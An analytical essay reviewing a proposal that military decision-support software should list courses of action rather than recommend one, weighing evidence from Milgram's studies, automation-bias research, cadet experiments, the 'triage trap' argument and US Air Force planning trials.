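French and Lindsay base their hope for a mild prompt on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. According to French and Lindsay, a rebellious peer or a second authority could "break the spell" just by asking questions, such as whether they should really be doing this. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, collected the results of all the variations, including these:

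| Variation | Volunteers who went to the maximum of 450 volts |
|---|---|
| One experimenter, in the room | 25 of 40 |
| Two fellow volunteers (actors) refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about going on | 4 of 20 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |

(The figure for the two experimenters comes from the second part of that variation, because the first part ended at 150 volts.)

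Dissent clearly made a large difference, but these dissenters did much more than ask questions. The peers defied the experimenter, and one of the two experimenters told the volunteer to stop. The peers also stayed in the room after refusing, so a volunteer who carried on did so in front of two people who had refused, after seeing that nothing bad happened to them. Software cannot set the example these people did, because it has nothing to lose by disobeying. The results with recorded instructions hint that an authority has less influence when no person is present, but those recordings urged volunteers to continue, and a recorded plea to stop might work differently.

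Milgram's experiments are an odd match for Haditha because nobody had ordered Wuterich to shoot. They fit a soldier who has received an unlawful order. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* provides newer evidence on that situation. In its experiment, 53 officer cadets were ordered to give shocks, and all of them refused at least once. In the experiment's two runs, 62% and 66% of the cadets refused in at least a tenth of the trials, compared with 75% and 71% of civilians tested earlier. A reminder would therefore reach people who already have some willingness to disobey, though perhaps less than civilians have.

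The reminder needs enough authority to stop a frightened or angry soldier, but soldiers may also obey a reminder with that much authority when it is wrong. French and Lindsay's own account of automation bias suggests that they would.

### When a reminder becomes a recommendation

French and Lindsay say that software may remind troops of the law but must leave its interpretation to humans. The second Haditha message violates this principle because the software must interpret the law to produce it. The software has to classify the men as likely civilians, select the rule that applies, and check whether the rule's exception is met. French and Lindsay could reply that the message contains no order and that the marine draws the conclusion himself. But the only conclusion he can draw from it is to hold fire, so in practice the message recommends a single course of action.

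French sets a different limit in *War and Technology* (in Boylan and Teays, 2022, *Ethics in the AI, technology, and information age*). She discusses an imagined system from Daniel Eichler and Ronald Thompson's article "59 Percent Likely Hostile". An app warns a soldier that three men are approaching, gives a 59% chance that they are hostile, and offers three choices: investigate further, hand the tracking to a drone, or arrange a strike. Eichler and Thompson worry that soldiers will treat 59% as certainty, and propose to teach them statistics. French thinks the problem is the label itself. She argues that a system may report where the men are and what they are doing, but should not label them as hostile or harmless, even with a percentage attached.

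French objects to the app even though it offers three options and so obeys the rule against offering only one. Her objection shows that the rule is not enough, because a label attached to the facts can push a soldier toward one option before the list appears. The same objection applies to the Haditha message, which uses the label "likely civilians."

The same chapter suggests a possible solution, because French wants systems that nudge troops toward assuming that a person is a noncombatant. On that principle, software could encourage restraint but never the use of force, and the Haditha message would be acceptable even though it is a recommendation. There is some evidence that soldiers would need the nudge. Danielson et al. (2024) found that people often assume unidentified bystanders are guilty unless proven innocent. Adopting this principle would make the design more coherent, but French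 and Lindsay would have to give up the claim that the machine is neutral. The software would also mistake some attackers for civilians, and an enemy who learned of the bias would imitate civilians more often. French herself notes that people quickly adapt to any new system and exploit its weaknesses.

### Who still makes the plans

Staff officers now devise the courses of action that an option generator would supply. French and Lindsay warn that handing over decision-making "in whole or in part" deprives soldiers of practice, and working out what could be done is surely part of making a decision. By their own argument, the option generator would deskill those officers. On this point they say only that troops are capable of finding solutions and might benefit from quick help.

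The lost skill would be partly moral. When Colonel Campbell held his fire in Somalia, he had thought of the option to wait himself. An officer who only chose from lists would get plenty of practice comparing plans but little devising new ones. Vallor's argument about supervisors also applies here, because officers need experience devising options to notice when a good one is missing.

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach US Army officers, describe the danger in Aristotle's terms in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They argue that repeatedly deferring to software shapes character as much as repeatedly exercising independent judgment does, even when the software's answers are better, but they offer no measurements. They mainly object to unreflective acceptance, and they also say that officers who routinely ignore useful tools may lack prudence. An officer who weighs three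 options against one another is at least reflecting, so a list should do less damage than a single recommendation.

The damage might also take years to appear. French mentions a study in which senior doctors mostly trusted their own judgment over an AI's advice, while less experienced doctors tended to defer to it. If officers are similar, those who learned to plan without the software could use its lists well, but their successors might not.

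Whether the staff or the software plans first could make a difference. Vallor suggested in 2013 that AI might point out morally important features of a battlefield, or give soldiers feedback on how well their decisions fit the norms of honour and restraint. Feedback comes after the human has made a first attempt. French and Lindsay's system could work this way too, because it needs a human plan before it can challenge the plan's assumptions. A staff would draft its own courses of action, and the software would then criticise them and add any the staff had missed. This would take longer, and a staff in a hurry would be tempted to skip its own draft. An army could also copy the Naval Academy and make officers practise without the software in exercises, but Vallor doubts that simulations carry enough moral weight to build real virtue.

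## How the proposal was received and how it has fared in tests

Few writers appear to have responded to the chapter in print, and no published review seems to assess the option generator. The clearest reuse is French's own, in *War and Technology*, where she quotes three passages from the chapter: on automation bias, on flawed equipment that the US military rushed into use, and on Ronald Arkin. All three are warnings or criticism. She does not discuss the option generator there, although she sees the appeal of navigation software that gives a commander "real-time options" for crossing unfamiliar ground.

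The University of Cambridge's *Workshop on Security and Human Behaviour (SHB 2022)* (2022) also lists both chapters beside French's name, among the working papers for a meeting on 30 and 31 May 2022. According to Schneier on Security's *Security and Human Behavior (SHB) 2022* (2022), the workshop is a small, annual, invitation-only gathering of about forty people who study the human side of security, including psychologists and lawyers. The listing is not a review or an endorsement of the chapters.

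*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a later work on the same question by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, cites Vallor on moral deskilling and Skitka on automation bias, but not French and Lindsay's chapter. The strongest objection to an AI that generates options also comes from someone who does not mention their proposal.

### The option that isn't on the list

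In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that software can take over a decision by controlling which options reach the commander. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the commander still sees the other targets. In the triage trap, those targets never appear on the screen, so the commander cannot weigh them.

Talbert's main example is a system that shows a single "best" target, which French and Lindsay's rule would forbid. But the argument applies to lists as well. Suppose the convoy officer's software finds three ways to deliver the water and misses a fourth:

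| Option | Chance of an attack | On the officer's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Valley road tonight | 10% | Yes |
| Ridge road tonight | 4% | Yes |
| Wait for an escort in the morning | 3% | Yes |
| Borrow a neighbouring unit's helicopter | 1% | No |

The software leaves the helicopter off the list because it searches only the equipment of the officer's own unit. The officer reads all three options, checks the estimates and chooses to wait for the escort, which is the safest option listed but carries three times the risk of using the helicopter. The officer did not defer to the software when choosing among the options, and a longer list would not help if it only added more roads.

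French and Lindsay could reply that the officer can always reject the list, and that they also want the software to expose blind spots. The second point doesn't help much here, because software with no data on the helicopter cannot alert the officer to it. A better reply is that human staffs forget options too. A tired staff without the software might have thought only of the valley road, in which case the list improved the decision even though it left out the best option. That reply holds only if the officer searches as hard with the software as without it. Skitka's students often missed what their aid did not report, and an officer with three reasonable plans on a screen may also stop looking for a fourth.

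Talbert's first remedy is for military doctrine to specify when a system must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or uncertainty, even if that makes it slower. This resembles French and Lindsay's rule but also covers the facts behind the options. It still would not guarantee that the helicopter appeared among the options. A note that the software had searched only the unit's own equipment might have prompted the officer to think of the helicopter.

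The other remedies mainly help people judge what the system already shows them. The people who find targets would not be the ones who authorise strikes. The system would hide its confidence score until an analyst had recorded a first judgment, and the person authorising a strike would explain in one sentence why the target qualifies. Questioning a target would take no more clicks than approving it. Talbert admits that such measures take time and staff, and would relax some of them in missile defence, where seconds matter.

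Talbert's evidence is mostly illustrative. In one training exercise, an AI system monitoring hotel cameras lost track of a role-player who left by a side exit in a simple disguise, head lowered. The system had ranked that camera's feed below others. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised the person's uneven walk. One anecdote cannot show how often this happens, but in this case the analyst could recover the option the system had left out only because the raw footage was still available.

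### Listing and recommending on the automation scale

Engineers had separated listing from recommending long before the chapter. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe ten levels at which a computer can take part in a decision:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
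4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto the action.
7. It acts, then informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

French and Lindsay draw their line between levels 3 and 4. Talbert's objection concerns the step from level 2 to level 3, where the computer starts leaving out options. A computer can work at level 2 when the choices are fixed, as with the twelve possible pairings of four guns with three targets. But nobody can list everything a convoy officer might do, so an option generator for real operations will nearly always work at level 3.

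Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested several of these levels in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen participants used an automated aid to decide which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One version of the aid gave only information. Three others gave advice by ranking all the possible pairings, showing the top three, or showing only the best. When the aid was fairly reliable, its occasional mistakes reduced accuracy more under all three kinds of advice than under information alone. When it was less reliable, its mistakes reduced accuracy under both advice and information alone.

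This finding is awkward for French and Lindsay because people who saw several options were also misled. It fits better with French's later view that software should report facts and leave the labelling to soldiers. But eighteen people are too few to rule out a difference between a list and a single recommendation, and the aid's lists reflected its own ranking. In their chapter, French and Lindsay don't say whether an option generator may rank its options. A ranked list meets their rule against offering only one option, but an officer in a hurry can treat the first item as a recommendation.

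In a newer and much larger experiment, reported in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024), 2,751 people classified images with the help of a system that offered a set of possible answers. People who had to choose from the set did better than people who could also choose an answer outside it. The result supports the use of shortlists, but not the freedom to go outside them, which French and Lindsay insist on. However, every image had one correct answer from a known list, and the designers could control how often the set contained it, which no one can do for a set of battle plans.

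### Australian cadets and the AI labels

Dobos and colleagues tested something closer to French and Lindsay's Haditha alerts than to their lists. In August and September 2024, 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy each played the gunner of a remote weapon, covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and watched twelve clips of about twenty seconds each. A stranger appeared in each clip, with a rifle or a camera in one series and a gun or a phone in the other. The cadets could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those object-recognition software produces, and some of these labels were wrong.

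The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they saw, and had perhaps become sceptical of the labels because the instructions warned that they could be incorrect.

In the series with the rifle and the camera, cadets were far less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera, so a good label could have helped a lot there. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logistic model, cadets who saw the sharper footage decided correctly about 93% of the time for the rifle and about 29% for the camera. On that reading, they shot most of the people holding cameras, and correct labels did not noticeably restrain them. This is discouraging for the message "Apparent civilian car detected", because a frightened marine would also have to notice and believe that label.

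The study could have missed a moderate effect of the labels in either direction, because the standard errors on the label estimates run from 0.21 to 0.43. The cadets also made their choices with a mouse, in safety, and were not given a list of options. Still, like the West Point study, it suggests that young officers are not easily swayed by a machine. It extends that finding because the Australian cadets could see the labels while they were deciding, whereas the West Point cadets answered before they saw any advice.

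### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has tested software that generates courses of action in a series of trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Its best-known figures come from the third trial, in autumn 2025. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, the software worked up to 90% faster than traditional methods, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. Human planners typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans passed. (Henley also reports that the software needed less than a minute. Going from 19 minutes to one would be a cut of about 95%, so the two figures may measure different things.)

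Henley does not define "valid" or say who judged the plans. The 97% figure is for the best tool from the seven teams, while the human figure is for typical performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports further caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment. The organisers deliberately put the human planners under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy vessel. Both sides received about twenty pages of briefing material, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

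The second trial had less favorable results. Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but that not all of the software's plans would work. The errors, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather, were subtle enough that an expert would have to look hard to find them. The third trial was poorly suited to revealing that kind of mistake because human controllers added the weather by hand.

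The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the second trial more favorably, reporting that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts could be true if the human plans also failed often. The article also reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. It says one algorithm's recommendations were 70% valid before a possible correction. At that rate, about 90 of every 300 plans would not work. A list of 300 would also add to the overload that an option generator is meant to relieve.

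The tools offer several options, and the Air Force says that humans make the final decisions. Ohlund also wanted the third trial's software to show the risks and possible losses attached to each plan, much like the advantages and drawbacks that French and Lindsay asked for. But the published figures measure the quality of the plans, not the quality of the choices people made from them or whether the plans were lawful or humane. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. This suggests that the tools are useful, but it also means that staff started from a machine-written draft, the practice most likely to deskill them.

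Later reports stress speed and workload. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) describes faster decisions and better teamwork between humans and machines in another battle-management experiment. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the trial's research lead, Elizabeth Frost, as saying that a well-designed team of humans and machines can free up an operator's mental resources. That is separate from whether officers use the freed attention to look for missing options, which is the question that matters most for Talbert's objection.

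### COA-GPT, Maven and the American rules

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a planner that researchers at the US Army's research laboratory built on large language models. It takes a mission in text and images, drafts courses of action within seconds, and revises them when the commander objects. In tests in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II, it outperformed planners trained by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error, but lost more of its own troops. The commander reviews and approves the drafts, which could mean choosing among several options or repeatedly correcting a single plan, and only the first would fit French and Lindsay's proposal.

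Systems for finding targets fit the proposal less well. According to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the conflict with Iran demonstrated how AI can speed up the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The institute warns that human analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendations. The US military's best-known platform for such work is the Maven Smart System, which helps to analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets, according to *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026). Prioritising targets means ranking them, so the software does more than list them. A ranked list of targets also differs from a set of courses of action in French and Lindsay's sense, because it may show the officer many things to strike but no alternative to striking.

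The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does little to settle how such software should present options. The January 2023 version applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It lists alerting operators to potential targets and prioritising selected ones as functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, so it can cover targeting software that forms part of a weapon system. It does not cover stand-alone planning software, which is not a weapon system, so an American planning tool could show a commander a single course of action without breaching the directive.
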